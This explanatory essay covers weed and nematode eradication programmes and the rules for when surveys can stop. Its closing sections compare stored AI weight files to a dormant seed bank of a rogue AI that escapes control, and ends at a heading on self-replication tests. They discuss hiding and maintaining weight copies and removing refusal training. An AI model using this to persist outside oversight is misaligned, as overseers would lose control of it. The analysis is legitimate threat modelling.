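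APHIS has one rule based only on waiting. Its *Pale Cyst Nematode Program Deregulation Protocol for Regulated Non-Agricultural Land* (2018) allows land to leave quarantine if it has been out of farming for 20 years and will not return to it. At a loss of 20% a year, about 1% of the eggs would still be alive by then, so the rule makes sense mainly because nobody will plant potatoes there.

### Containment in New York

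New York has managed the golden nematode (*Globodera rostochiensis*) by keeping its numbers low. Hickman and Dandurand describe a four-year rotation there: two years of resistant potatoes, one year of a non-host and one year of susceptible potatoes. Suppose each resistant crop removes 90% of the eggs, the non-host year removes 20%, and the remaining eggs multiply 50-fold on the susceptible crop. Every 100 eggs at the start would become 40 by the end. If the resistant crops removed only 80% each, there would be 160, so the method depends heavily on a good resistant variety. The aim is to stay below 0.2 eggs per cubic centimetre of soil, a density at which the nematode spreads little. That still allows about 200 million eggs per acre in the top 25 cm. Farmers can grow potatoes three years in four but must keep up the rotation indefinitely. New York land can still leave quarantine, and APHIS's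 *PPQ by the numbers 2025* (2025) records the release of about 1,004 acres there, compared with 232 in Idaho. Idaho could not easily copy the rotation even if it gave up on eradication, because it has no suitable resistant potato.

### Growers' objections

Idaho growers have long objected to the quarantine's strict testing and cleaning requirements. Around 2015, a group of East Idaho farmers went to Boise to plead their case, according to PotatoPro's *Idaho Ends Quarantine on First Field in 19-Year Pale Cyst Nematode Battle*. The first infested field APHIS released had been under restrictions for 13 years, ever since the agency confirmed the nematode there.

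Hickman and Dandurand cite an estimate that the nematode costs Idaho's potato industry US$30 million a year, offset by US$5 million from other crops. The loss looks high, because the land now under quarantine is about 1% of the state's potato acreage, and 1% of the 2024 crop was worth about US$13 million. The estimate may include other costs, or date from when the quarantine was larger.

Some growers also sued. In March 2018 a federal court ruled for APHIS on two claims and found that the growers had abandoned two more, according to APHIS's *Pale Cyst Nematode (PCN) Eradication Program* (2018). The agency apparently lost at least part of the remaining two, and it cited the ruling when it later opened its release protocols to public comment.

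APHIS answers the growers that other countries would not have reopened their markets without the quarantine. In 2006 Canada, Mexico and South Korea stopped importing Idaho potatoes, and Japan stopped importing any potatoes from the United States. All four have since reopened their markets, and Japan readmitted Idaho potatoes in 2017. Some restrictions remain on potatoes from the infested area. APHIS attributes its trading partners' confidence to the clean surveys outside the infested fields. This supports having a quarantine and surveying widely around it, but it does not show that a field inside the quarantine needs three more clean crops after passing the greenhouse test.

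The seven failures are a better argument for that requirement. If APHIS had released fields after the greenhouse test, those seven fields would have returned to ordinary farming with living eggs in the soil, and machinery could have carried the eggs elsewhere.

APHIS cannot finish testing a field until someone grows potatoes there, so how soon the remaining fields leave quarantine now depends partly on their owners. In 2025, farmers planted potatoes on only one infested field.

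## Kochia in Western Australia and the factors that decide success

The Idaho programme has run since 2006 and has released one infested field. Western Australia eradicated kochia (*Bassia scoparia*), a tumbleweed that farmers had sown there, in about ten years. Short-lived seed probably helped, since most kochia seed germinates or dies within a year and crews did not have to wait long for the seed in the soil to run out. But reviews of other weed programmes suggest that short-lived seed is not enough, because many programmes run into trouble long before the lifespan of the seed limits them.

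### From forage crop to eradicated weed

Kochia seed arrived in May 1990 in a mix meant to grow livestock feed on farmland too salty for ordinary crops. Dodd and Randall report in *Eradication of kochia (Bassia scoparia (L.) A.J.Scott, Chenopodiaceae) in Western Australia* that landholders had sown it at 68 sites up to 850 km apart by late 1991, and that it was growing wild at 52 of them by 1992. Dead plants full of seed break off at the ground and roll away in the wind. At two sites this enlarged the infestation from under 10 hectares in spring 1992 to 750 hectares by January 1993. The total infested area peaked at 3,277 hectares that year.

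Officials had an unusual advantage because the merchant who sold the seed had kept records of the buyers. Most buyers had sown it on bare salty patches that were easy to find. Many had also fenced these patches to keep livestock out, and the fences stopped the tumbleweeds. Kochia grows up to 1.5 metres tall and usually takes several months to flower, so crews had time to find it. They sprayed the plants or put dense flocks of sheep on them.

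The national and state governments agreed in March 1993 to share the cost, the first time they had done so for a new weed. They spent A$176,093 over four years. Labour, including 1,942 property inspections, brought the total to about A$494,600. That is roughly A$150 per hectare infested at the peak, compared with about A$5,600 per hectare for branched broomrape in South Australia.

The number of infested farms fell from 52 in January 1993 to six in February 1996. In May 1996, thousands of kochia plants turned up 50 km from the nearest known infested farm. They had spread from two unreported demonstration plots that a local conservation group had probably sown in 1991.

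Finding unreported plots like these could have added decades to a programme against broomrape. Kochia seed is reported to last one to three years, and Dodd and Randall say that the seed bank is largely exhausted within 12 months. If that means 95% of the seed is lost each year, 10 million seeds would fall to an expected one in a little over five years, compared with 50 to 70 years for broomrape. Kochia was last seen in the state in March 2000, less than four years after the unreported plots were found.

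The programme originally counted a site as clear if inspections found no kochia for three years. This proved too short, because plants came up at a few sites after four or five clean years. Some of the seed may have lived longer than expected, or crews may have missed a plant. Dodd and Randall recommended a five-year period, though even that would have been too short for a site where kochia returned after five clean years. The Invasive Plants and Animals Committee (2016), a government body, reports that plants disappeared from treated areas within two years of the first treatment, but that cannot be true of every site.

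In 2002 Dodd and Randall did not yet claim eradication. The state's Department of Primary Industries and Regional Development now lists the weed as eradicated from Western Australia on its web page *Kochia*, last updated in 2020.

### Success rates across many programmes

The kochia programme had so many advantages that its success cannot show which mattered most. Western Australia's programme against skeleton weed, which began in 1974, had fewer. It cleared about half of the farms that had been in quarantine long enough to judge, but wind carries the seed and the weed kept spreading. Crews found an average of eight newly infested farms a year between 1973 and 1981, and 99 in the 1995–96 season.

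Comparing many programmes separates the causes better. In 2002 Rejmánek and Pitcairn published a study of 53 infestations of 18 weeds in California over 28 years. Infestations smaller than a hectare could usually be eradicated. About a third of attempts had succeeded on infestations of 1 to 100 hectares, and about a quarter had succeeded on those of 100 to 1,000 hectares. Costs rose so quickly with area that they thought success unlikely above 1,000 hectares.

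Results from New Zealand are much worse. Howell's *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* followed all 111 programmes that the country's Department of Conservation started between July 1998 and June 2004, which targeted 43 species at 1,412 infestations. By 2008 the department had abandoned 21 of the programmes, and only four had no plants left at any known infestation. One of those four had reached that point only in the final year, so its success was still uncertain. The department had expected to finish 47 programmes by then. It had finished one of them and abandoned 13, and in 18 it had not cleared any infestations.

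The Galápagos programme did little better, with four successes among the 30 plant eradication projects that Gardener, Atkinson and Rentería (2010) reviewed in *Eradications and people*.

California's record looks better partly because Rejmánek and Pitcairn counted single infestations, while a New Zealand programme succeeded only if it cleared every infestation of a weed in its district. The New Zealand programmes averaged about 13 infestations each. If each infestation independently had an 80% chance of extirpation, only about 5% of programmes with 13 infestations would clear them all.

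### Why seed longevity did not predict progress

Howell tested ten factors that might explain what share of its listed infestations each programme had cleared by 2008. One was seed longevity, which he sorted into four classes, from weeds that produce no seed to weeds whose seed lasts more than five years. It had no clear relationship with progress, and neither did the infested area at the start. The four successful programmes had each begun with less than a hectare infested in total, but so had many others that made much less progress.

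The strongest predictor was which of the department's districts ran the programme. Crews had cleared an average of 66% of infestations in the best group of districts and 0.7% in the worst. Howell suspects that some districts choose easier targets, search more thoroughly and keep better records, but he had no data to test this. The statistical support for the grouping was also fairly weak.

These results are weaker evidence against the importance of seed persistence than they look. Howell counted an infestation as cleared if crews found no plants there that year, so a cleared infestation could still have a full seed bank. The continuing programmes had also run for only five to ten years, which is too short for it to matter much whether seed survives for five years or thirty. Nearly half of the 90 continuing programmes had not cleared a single infestation. They were still struggling to kill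 the plants above ground, and would have had difficulty even if the seed had died within a year.

The most common reason for abandoning a programme, which applied to 15 of the 21, was that the weed was growing in more places than anyone had thought. In Whangarei, crews working on butterfly bush found 131 new infestations in four years. Howell cites work on two blackberry species in the Galápagos, where a thorough search cost up to three times as much as searching and treating the known infestations. None of the New Zealand programmes had spent that much on searching.

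Lack of access was a less common reason for giving up. The department abandoned four programmes because the weed would keep coming back from neighbouring districts or from private land that crews could not enter. The owner of one valley on O'ahu similarly delayed the miconia crews.

Crews also skipped many visits, typically because an infestation was remote or hard to get to. In 35 of the 90 continuing programmes, they visited fewer than three-quarters of the known infestations in an average year, and some infestations went unchecked for several years. Programmes that visited more of their infestations made more progress. Some staff told Howell that they could not see the value of spending all day searching for a weed and not finding it, even though a monitoring period consists of such days.

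Many staff blamed a lack of money, but the hours spent on a programme were not clearly related to its progress. Money may still matter, because districts probably spend more hours on their worst infestations, which would hide any benefit from the extra work.

### How missed plants and long-lived seed combine

Seed persistence and detectability are hard to separate, because a programme that runs for longer has more chances to miss a plant. Cacho, Hester and Spring (2007), in *Applying search theory to determine the feasibility of eradicating an invasive population*, studied this by combining a model of a weed's life cycle with search theory, which military researchers developed for tasks such as spotting ships from aircraft. The theory starts from coverage, the area a crew effectively searches divided by the total area:

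c = S × T × R / A

Here S is walking speed, T is the time spent searching and A is the area. R is the effective sweep width, which measures how easy the plant is to see. It is the width of a strip, centred on the searcher, for which the number of plants missed inside the strip equals the number found outside it.

In the model's basic case, a searcher walks 1,000 metres an hour with a sweep width of 20 metres, so an hour's search of one hectare (10,000 square metres) gives a coverage of 2. The share of plants found also depends on the route. A crew walking evenly spaced parallel lines finds about 79% of plants at a coverage of 1 and 99% at a coverage of 2, while one wandering at random finds 63% and 86% (1 − e^(−c), where c is the coverage). Cacho and colleagues also assume that treatment kills 95% of the plants found.

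The table applies these figures to a site where one new plant comes up each year and a crew searches once a year along parallel lines. The last two columns give the chance that at least one plant survives.

| Search time per hectare | Plants killed per survey | Over 5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 75% | 76% | 99.7% |
| One hour | 94% | 27% | 71% |
| One and a half hours | 95% | 23% | 64% |

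A crew that searches for an hour per hectare has a good chance of killing every plant if the seed bank lasts five years, but will probably let at least one survive if it lasts twenty. A survivor that sheds seed prolongs the programme, which creates more chances to miss plants. Searching for longer than an hour barely helps, because the crew already finds almost every plant. The remaining failures are plants that survive treatment, so a better herbicide would help more.

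Cacho and colleagues ran the full model for a perennial weed that matures in a year. Eradication took at least 15 years when the seed lasted five years, and at least 24 when it lasted ten. Eradication takes longer than the seed lasts partly because of how the model defines longevity. The survival rates imply that a seed life of "five years" means 0.1% of the seed is still alive after five years, which can be a lot of seed in a dense infestation.

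The cheapest programmes took even longer, 31 and 41 years, because they saved money by searching less each year. For the five-year seed, the cheapest option cost $1,827 a hectare in present value, and the 15-year programme cost $1,972. Paying 8% more therefore shortens the programme from 31 years to 15. That seems well worth it, since a government is more likely to keep funding the shorter programme.

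The model assumes that crews know where the weed is, can enter all of the land and search it every year. These conditions often did not hold in New Zealand. Panetta and Timmins, in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, state more generally that crews must remove a weed faster than it increases, at every population density. This is usually hardest near the end, when a crew may search for days to find one plant.

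### How large an infestation is worth eradicating

How long seeds survive also affects whether eradication is worth starting. In *Weed Invasions*, Cacho, Wise and colleagues (2004) compared the costs and benefits of eradicating Scotch broom, containing it and doing nothing. Under eradication, crews had to return to each cleared area every year until the seed there was dead. Containment costs did not depend on how long the seed lasted.

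For broom that spreads 4 km a year, eradication was the best choice for infestations up to about 18,800 hectares if the seed lasted seven years, and up to about 5,400 hectares if it lasted twenty. For broom that spreads 100 metres a year, the limits were 40 and 5 hectares respectively. Eradication is less worthwhile when the weed spreads slowly because the weed does less damage if nobody acts.

The larger limits are probably too generous, because the model assumes that no plants are missed and that funding lasts as long as the seed does. Rejmánek and Pitcairn based their limit of about 1,000 hectares on actual programmes, but kochia far exceeded it, with a peak area of 3,277 hectares. That figure overstates the work involved, since two sites made up 1,500 hectares of it, and rolling plants had scattered seed across them in lines. In late 1992, 38 of the 52 infestations covered 10 hectares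 or less.

### What specialists now conclude

By 2015 two of the most ambitious weed eradication programmes ever attempted had failed, presumably those against branched broomrape and Siam weed. *Weed eradication feasibility* (Panetta 2015) reviewed the research from those programmes and proposed judging a weed by how long it takes to mature, how long its seed lasts and how it spreads. Combining these traits gives eight types of weed. The easiest to eradicate mature slowly, have short-lived seed, and spread only short distances or with human help. Panetta suspects that few weeds are like this. The hardest mature quickly, have long-lived seed, and spread by wind, water or animals. They include several water plants that floods can carry a long way, and probably limnocharis.

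Kochia is not among the easiest weeds to eradicate. It seeds in its first year and spreads on the wind, so short-lived seed is the only one of the three traits that clearly helps eradication. Fences and sales records made up for much of this disadvantage, and a classification based on the plant's biology would not predict either. Panetta concludes that the future of weed eradication probably depends on choosing targets earlier and more shrewdly.

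Boneseed, a South African shrub, is too widespread in south-eastern Australia for anyone to attempt eradication there. But Batchelor, Scott and Webber (2025) argue in *Two decades of progress targeting boneseed (Chrysanthemoides monilifera subsp. monilifera)* that Western Australia can still eradicate it, because the populations there are small, mostly separate and slow to spread. The state has aimed to do so since 2006. Several agencies have worked on it without lasting coordination, and their efforts became more uneven after national funding ended in 2013.

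Batchelor and colleagues want a carefully planned programme over the next two decades, with long-term funding. Estimates of how long boneseed's seed survives range from at least three years to nine. A plant can seed in its second year and produce up to 50,000 seeds annually. If 0.1% of seeds are still alive after nine years, 50,000 seeds would take about 14 years at that rate to fall to an expected one. A two-year gap in funding would give a seedling time to mature and shed that many. If this happened after about year six, the programme would have to run for more than two decades.

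## How programmes calculate when to stop looking

Western Australia could plan two decades of work against boneseed and still need a rule for when to stop. Crews who have found nothing for several years cannot tell from that alone whether the seed is dead or dormant, and every extra year of searching uses money that could go to another weed. Some programmes wait as long as the seed can live. Others search until they reach a set level of confidence that the weed is gone, or count points for the work they have done. A fourth approach, from decision theory, compares the cost of more searching with the cost of stopping too soon.

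### Waiting, confidence and points

The simplest rule is to wait out the longest recorded life of the seed. The broomrape programme required 12 years without a find, and the Siam weed programme required seven. Panetta and colleagues trace the seven years to a single field study of how fast the seed bank ran down. This rule is easy to explain to a farmer, but it depends on accurate seed data, and for miconia the longest recorded seed life kept rising while the programmes ran.

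The count of clean years may also be wrong. Crews are never certain to find a plant that is there, as Burgman, McCarthy and colleagues point out in *Improving decisions for invasive species management*, so the recorded time since the last find is an upper limit on the time since a plant last grew there. A paddock with seven recorded clean years may have had a plant in year three that nobody saw.

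A confidence rule deals with this by estimating how likely crews were to miss the weed. Managers typically stop when the chance that the weed is still present falls below 5% or 1%. Suppose a crew has an 80% chance of detecting a weed on each survey, and two surveys find nothing. If the weed were present, there would be a 4% chance of missing it both times. A manager who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the weed was gone should now put the chance that it is present at about 3.8%, while one who started at 90% should put it at about 0.4%. Under a 1% rule, only the second manager would stop, so the decision depends a lot on how well the earlier control work went.

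Queensland's witchweed programme awards points for treatments as well as surveys, but a score of 100 does not correspond to any particular chance that the seed is dead. Idaho's direct tests on nematode eggs give better evidence than any of these rules, though officials there still had to choose how many clean potato crops to require.

None of these rules accounts for how much harm a mistake would do. Under a 5% rule, a weed that could ruin a district's crops gets the same amount of searching as one that would be a minor nuisance.

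### When another survey costs more than it saves

Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, call it "fanciful" to be sure that an invasive plant is gone, because crews miss plants and seed banks persist. They recommend that a programme stop looking when the expected costs of continuing exceed the expected benefits. Each clean survey lowers the chance of declaring eradication while the weed is still there and can escape, but by less than the survey before it. The price of a survey stays about the same, so eventually another survey costs more than its expected benefit.

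Stochastic dynamic programming gives the exact best number of clean surveys by working backwards from the last possible decision to find the best choice at every earlier one. A simple rule of thumb came close to the exact answer. Applied to bitterweed (*Helenium amarum*), an American annual that took 39 years to eradicate from south-eastern Queensland, the method showed that officials had stopped at a cautious point, given the plausible range for each number in the calculation.

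The same approach works for animals. Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues, in *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*, used it for foxes on Phillip Island, off the coast of Victoria. They write the expected cost of declaring eradication after d years without a fox as

cost = (d − 1) × yearly management cost + chance that foxes remain × cost of a false declaration

Managing the foxes cost about A$160,000 a year. If managers declared them gone too soon, they might have to repeat the previous six years of work, at a cost of A$960,000. An estimated 11 foxes remained in June 2012. If crews kept working at the same rate and found no more, there would be a 69% chance after three years that the foxes were gone. Stopping then has the lowest expected cost of any date, about A$620,000, which is A$320,000 for management plus 31% of A$960,000.

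Declaring success with a 31% chance of being wrong is the cheapest choice only because the cost of a false declaration covers nothing except repeating the work. Foxes had helped reduce the island's little penguins from ten colonies to one, and almost 500,000 people a year pay to see the remaining colony. When Rout and colleagues raised the cost of a false declaration to A$16 million, the best time to stop moved to as late as nine years, when the chance that the foxes were gone was above 95%. Managers who care about the penguins should probably wait closer to nine years than three.

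Foxes are also an easier case than weeds, because a surviving fox, unlike a dormant seed, has to move around and eat.

### A simplified calculation

The following sketch adapts the approach to a seed bank. It is an illustration and not Regan and colleagues' own formula. Let s be the chance that the seed bank survives a given year, and d the chance that a crew detects it that year if it does. The seed bank remains alive and unfound only if it survives and the crew misses it, which has a chance each year of

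r = s × (1 − d)

Starting from a seed bank that is certainly alive, the chance that it is alive and unfound after n yearly surveys is r^n. The total expected cost is then

n × survey cost + r^n × escape cost

Suppose an escape costs as much as 1,000 surveys, s is 0.7, and d is 0.5. Then r is 0.35. After six surveys, the expected cost of an escape is 1,000 × 0.35^6, or about 1.84 surveys. A seventh survey reduces it to 0.64, which saves about 1.2 surveys, more than the survey itself costs. An eighth would save only about 0.4, so the programme should stop at seven.

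Calculus gives the exact minimum. The cost stops falling when one more unit of surveying saves exactly what it costs, which happens at

n = ln(K × −ln r) ÷ (−ln r)

where K is the escape cost measured in surveys. For r = 0.35, −ln r is 1.05, and n is ln(1,050) ÷ 1.05, or 6.6 years. If the weed is much harder to find and d is only 0.05, then r is 0.665, −ln r is 0.408, and n is ln(408) ÷ 0.408, or 14.7 years.

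The table compares this with confidence rules applied to the same seed bank.

| Stopping rule | Years if d = 0.5 | Years if d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance that it is alive and unfound | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| 1% chance that it is alive and unfound | 4.4 | 11.3 |
| Lowest cost, escape costs 100 surveys | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Lowest cost, escape costs 1,000 surveys | 6.6 | 14.7 |
| Lowest cost, escape costs 10,000 surveys | 8.8 | 20.4 |

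When the weed is easy to find, a 1% rule is about right if an escape costs as much as 100 surveys, and too lax if it costs as much as 1,000. Managers often have only a rough idea of the escape cost, but that is enough, because a tenfold increase in the cost adds 2.2 years to the search if the weed is easy to find and 5.6 years if it is hard to find.

Detection has a larger effect. When d is 0.05, the surveys do very little, because the chance that the seed bank is alive and unfound falls by 33.5% a year with them and would fall by 30% without them. The programme could pay about two and a half times as much for each survey and still spend slightly less overall, if the extra money raised d to 0.5.

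The sketch leaves out several things that matter in practice, most importantly that s applies to the seed bank as a whole, not to each seed. If 30% of seeds die each year, 10 million seeds take about 45 years to fall to an expected one. For most of that time, the seed bank is almost certain to survive each year, so s is close to 1. The calculation therefore fits only the last stage, when few seeds are left, and managers who applied it to a fresh infestation would stop far too soon.

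The chance of detection, d, also varies because witchweed needs a host, so d is close to zero in a year when the field is under soybean or tobacco. After six clean surveys with d at 0.5, there is a 0.2% chance that the seed bank is alive but undetected. If no host grew in any of those years, the chance is 12%, though the survey record would look the same.

The chance of detecting a plant can also change within a season. Orange hawkweed, an invasive plant in the Australian Alps, has bright flowers. In *Optimal schedule for monitoring a plant incursion*, Bonneau, Hauser and colleagues put the chance of detecting it on one visit at 47% before it flowers and 99% once it does. Waiting for flowers makes the plant easier to find but leaves less time to kill it before it seeds. The researchers calculated that eight well-timed visits a season would be 99% effective, while crews were making 12. A programme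 that can make only four visits or fewer should make them when the plant is likely to start flowering, and any extra visits should come earlier. The model covers only one plant at one site, but it suggests that a programme can sometimes get better evidence from fewer visits.

A subtler problem with r^n is that it is calculated before the first survey. Once the surveys have come back clean, managers can rule out the cases in which a crew would have found something, so the chance that the seed bank is alive is higher than r^n. After seven clean surveys with d at 0.5, it is 0.14%, compared with 0.06% from r^n. Using the higher chance moves the best stopping time from 6.6 years to 7.4 when d is 0.5, and from 14.7 to 15.0 when d is 0.05.

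Managers also rarely know s or d accurately. In *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species*, Rout, Thompson and McCarthy (2009) criticise Regan and colleagues and a follow-up study for not allowing for uncertainty in their estimates. Uncertainty about detection is a reason to keep looking for longer. In the sketch, suppose a manager thinks that d is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05. Using the average, 0.275, gives a stopping time of 9.6 years. Averaging the costs of the two cases instead gives 13 years, because stopping too early is very expensive if the weed is hard to find.

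### Judging from the pattern of past finds

Many programmes have no good estimate of detection or persistence, but nearly all have a record of when they found plants. The follow-up study, *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* (Rout, Salomon and McCarthy, 2009), estimates the chance that the weed is present from the pattern of finds in this record, using a method that the statistician Andrew Solow published in 1993. It keeps Regan and colleagues' comparison of costs.

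A long gap without finds is stronger evidence that a species has gone if people used to find it often. Suppose a crew found a weed ten separate times in ten years and then not at all for five. If the weed were still there and just as easy to find, each find would have had a two-thirds chance of falling in the first ten of the 15 years. The chance that all ten did is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%, so the weed has probably gone or become much rarer. With only two finds in the first ten years, the chance would be 44%, and the same gap would be very weak evidence.

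Solow's method assumes that the rate of sightings stays constant while the species is present, which is a poor assumption for a weed that crews are killing. Suppose they find 20 plants in the first year, then 10, 5, 2 and 1, and none in the sixth. Finds had roughly halved every year, so the crews should have expected only about 0.6 of a plant in year six, and would have found none more than half the time even if the weed was still there. The year without finds is therefore close to worthless as evidence that the weed is gone. Under Solow's method it would look like strong evidence, because at a constant rate the chance that all 38 finds would fall in the first five years is about 0.1%.

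Rout, Salomon and McCarthy also tested a declining rate and found that it generally required more clean surveys before a programme could declare eradication. The declining rate is probably the safer choice for most weed programmes. The record can still be misleading if crews searched less in later years, as they did in the Carolinas, because finds would fall whether or not the weed was dying out.

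The method has a rule of thumb and an even simpler approximation, and both came close to the exact answer. A manager could use the approximation with a list of finds and a calculator, which is an advantage over methods that need years of burial trials.

### Predicting the length of a whole programme

Panetta and colleagues built a model to estimate how long a government will have to pay for work at hundreds of sites, which a stopping rule for one site cannot be used to do. Its only inputs are the area of each infestation, a yearly record of whether crews found the weed there, and an estimate of how long the seed lasts.

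Each year in the model, some of the active area moves into monitoring, which is called progression, and some of the monitored area reverts. The chance of reversion falls with the number of clean years, i, according to

R(i) = a + b × ln(i)

Here, a is the reversion rate in the first year of monitoring, and b, which is negative, sets how fast the rate falls after that. Land leaves the model once it has been clear for the required number of years, and the programme ends when no land is left. Panetta and colleagues ran the model 250 times for each weed with random variation in both rates, using records from 1999 to 2008.

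| | Branched broomrape | Siam weed |
|---|---|---|
| Infested area in 2008 | 7,450 ha | 14,778 ha |
| Share of that area in monitoring | 78% | 10% |
| Average yearly progression | 70% | 12% |
| Reversion in first year of monitoring | 20% | 32% |
| Reversion in fifth year of monitoring | 5% | 4% |
| Clean years required | 12 | 7 |
| Shortest possible time from 2008 | 22 years | 23 years |
| Average prediction from 2008 | 62 years | 248 years |

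The Siam weed area is much larger than the 159 hectares of known infestations listed in official notices, at least partly because it includes a 200-metre buffer around the outermost plants.

Even the shortest possible times are well above the required 12 and seven clean years, probably because the first-year reversion rate stays at its field value in those runs. If a third of Siam weed infestations revert in their first year of monitoring, a third of those revert again after the next attempt, and so on, nearly 15,000 hectares take about 17 years to fall below one. The last hectare then needs seven clean years.

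For broomrape, reversion was the main obstacle. Progression was above 70% in four of the nine years, high enough for the 22-year minimum, but too many paddocks reverted from monitoring to active. A rough calculation with the average rates suggests that moving every active paddock into monitoring within a year would save about six years, while halving the reversion rates would save nearly 20. Panetta and Lawes (2007), in *Evaluation of the Australian branched broomrape (Orobanche ramosa) eradication program*, reached a similar conclusion from earlier data and thought that a cheap way to destroy the seed would help most.

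The Siam weed programme had the opposite problem, because so few infestations entered monitoring. Even if none had ever reverted, progression of 12% a year would have taken about 76 years to reduce the active area to one hectare. The programme needed 20% progression to have any prospect of finishing within 60 years, but the rate never exceeded 14%. Panetta and colleagues blame inconsistent visits and the difficulty of treating some sites in time, which presumably let plants seed. More staff can fix this, and the programme's annual budget had recently doubled to A$1.3 million.

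The 248-year figure may even be too low. The yearly progression rates that Panetta and colleagues list for Siam weed average 8.5%, not the 12% they give as the mean. Seven clean years may also be too few, because a dense hectare at Bingil Bay could have had living seed for almost 20 years. One group of infestations had an unusually high reversion rate in its seventh year of monitoring, when the programme would have declared them free of the weed, though the group contained only seven infestations.

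The model also assumes that crews have found every infestation, which was untrue for both weeds. It is too pessimistic in one respect, because it returns an infestation to active status whenever a plant appears, even if a crew kills the plant before it seeds.

Killing seed directly might have changed both predictions. The broomrape programme planned to fumigate the whole infested area with methyl bromide once it had shrunk to about 200 hectares. At about A$20,000 a hectare, this would have cost around A$4 million, roughly one year's budget, and could have taken 20 years off a 50-year programme. Fire might have helped against Siam weed in seasonally dry country. At a site near Townsville, 89% of the seed was on the soil surface, and a single fire destroyed 72.5% of that, or almost two-thirds of the whole seed bank.

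Better estimates of seed life would have made only a limited difference. Changing the assumed life of broomrape seed by two years clearly changed what a 25-year programme had to achieve, but had very little effect on a 50-year one. In a slow programme, most of the time goes on infestations that keep reverting or never enter monitoring, and the final wait is a small part of the total.

The average time since the last find is a quick measure of progress, but it can hide the sites that matter most. Burgman and colleagues give the example of two sites, one clear for zero years and the other for 14. Their average is the same as for two sites that have each been clear for seven years, but the weed is definitely alive at one site in the first pair. The researchers suggest plotting each site separately or estimating the chance that the weed is present at each one.

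### Who pays for each mistake

A programme can declare eradication while the weed is still there, or keep surveying after it has gone. Rout (2009), in *Declaring eradication of invasive species*, argues that managers should state both risks explicitly so that others can see and challenge the decision. Surveying for too long wastes money. If managers stop too early, the weed can grow unnoticed and do damage, and Rout (2017), in *Declaring Eradication of an Invasive Species*, also counts the cost of restarting the campaign.

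Stopping too early and stopping too late rarely cost the same. In the sketch with a hard-to-find weed, stopping at about 15 years is best, with an expected cost of 17 surveys. Stopping at 20 years raises the cost to about 20 surveys, and stopping at 10 years raises it to 27. A manager who is unsure should therefore stop later rather than earlier, as officials did with bitterweed.

Governments may do the opposite, because a government that funds surveys pays for every unnecessary one out of its current budget, while much of the damage from stopping too soon falls years later on farmers, neighbouring states or native species. In the sketch, a government that counted only a tenth of the escape cost as its own would stop after 9 years instead of 15, and an escape would be ten times as likely.

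Quarantine can instead lead an agency to keep looking for too long. Idaho's potato growers lose income for every extra year of restrictions, while the agency that decides when to lift them does not, and it has trading partners to reassure. Growers therefore have good reason to suspect that such an agency will be too cautious, though the seven failed fields suggest the caution was justified in this case.

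Under cost-sharing, some of those who would suffer from an escape help pay for the work. The Siam weed and Mackay witchweed programmes shared costs this way, but the broomrape programme had no such arrangement with farmers.

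## Stored copies of AI weights as a dormant stage

The weights of an AI model are the numerical values it learns during training. Anyone with the weights file, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model. A rogue AI is one that keeps itself running outside the control of any person or organisation. Eliminating one would require stopping every running copy and also dealing with the stored copies of its weights, since any of these could be used to restart it.

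### Running copies and stored copies

A running copy uses chips and power and usually exchanges data over a network, so investigators can look for this activity and cut off the power or the connection. A stored copy is a file that cannot act, learn or copy itself, and on an unplugged drive it uses no power and produces no network traffic. Unlike a dormant seed, which germinates by itself when conditions suit it, stored weights stay inactive until a person or another running program loads them.

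A rogue AI may also consist of more than its weights. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, depends on written instructions and on software that lets the model use tools. Any copy of the weights could be dangerous again if training made the model dangerous, but if the danger came from the instructions, someone would have to restore those too. That extra step offers little protection, because the instructions and software are much smaller than the weights and fit easily on the same drive.

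### The size of the file

A model's learned values are called parameters, and each typically takes one or two bytes to store. Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it, because the weights have to be in the fast memory of specialised chips for the model to answer at a useful speed. The figures in the table are based on one byte per parameter and 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, and they leave out the extra memory that a running model needs. The two smaller models belong to Qwen, a family whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba releases publicly.

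| Model | Size of weights | Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second | Chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 GB | 2 hours 20 minutes | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 GB | 16 minutes | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 GB | Under 4 minutes | 1 |

Hiding 14 expensive chips and their power supply for years would be difficult, but hiding a drive is easy. The difference is smaller for the smallest model, which can run on one chip.

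### How long a stored copy lasts

No storage medium is permanent. Hard drives fail mechanically, and flash memory slowly loses the electric charge that records the data. Manufacturers typically rate archival tape for about 30 years in cool, dry storage.

If 5% of drives become unreadable each year and nobody looks after them, one drive has a 60% chance of being readable after 10 years and a 36% chance after 20. At that rate, if someone hides ten drives in different places, the chance that at least one is readable is about 99% after 20 years and 55% after 50. The number of readable copies therefore shrinks with neglect, much as a seed bank does.

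Copies that somebody maintains need not degrade. The keeper first computes a checksum, a short code derived from every bit of the file. If even one bit changes later, the checksum will almost certainly change too, so the keeper can spot a damaged copy and replace it with a copy of a good one. The replacement is identical to the original, however many times the keeper does this.

With three drives, a yearly check and the same 5% failure rate, the keeper loses the file only if all three drives fail in the same year. The chance of that is 0.05^3, or about 0.01% a year and roughly 1% over a century. This assumes that the drives fail independently, which they would not if they were all in one building that burned down. The keeper may not know what the file is, because many organisations use backup systems that automatically copy everything on a disk.

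### Weights that a developer cannot take back

Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A developer can then delete its own copy, but not the copies on other people's drives. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later, saying that it had missed a required test for toxic output. People who had downloaded the weights put them back online, and the model stayed in circulation. WizardLM-2 was not a rogue AI and nobody was trying to destroy every copy, but after about a day the developer could no longer recall the weights.

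Stored copies also make safety problems in published weights hard to fix. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a developer cannot patch weaknesses in weights it no longer hosts, and that users can cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. The report, which covers models released up to October 2025, puts open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, within a year many private drives will hold a model about as capable as today's best.

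### Tests of self-replication

So far, people have made these copies. Researchers have tested in two main ways whether an AI system could make and place them itself.

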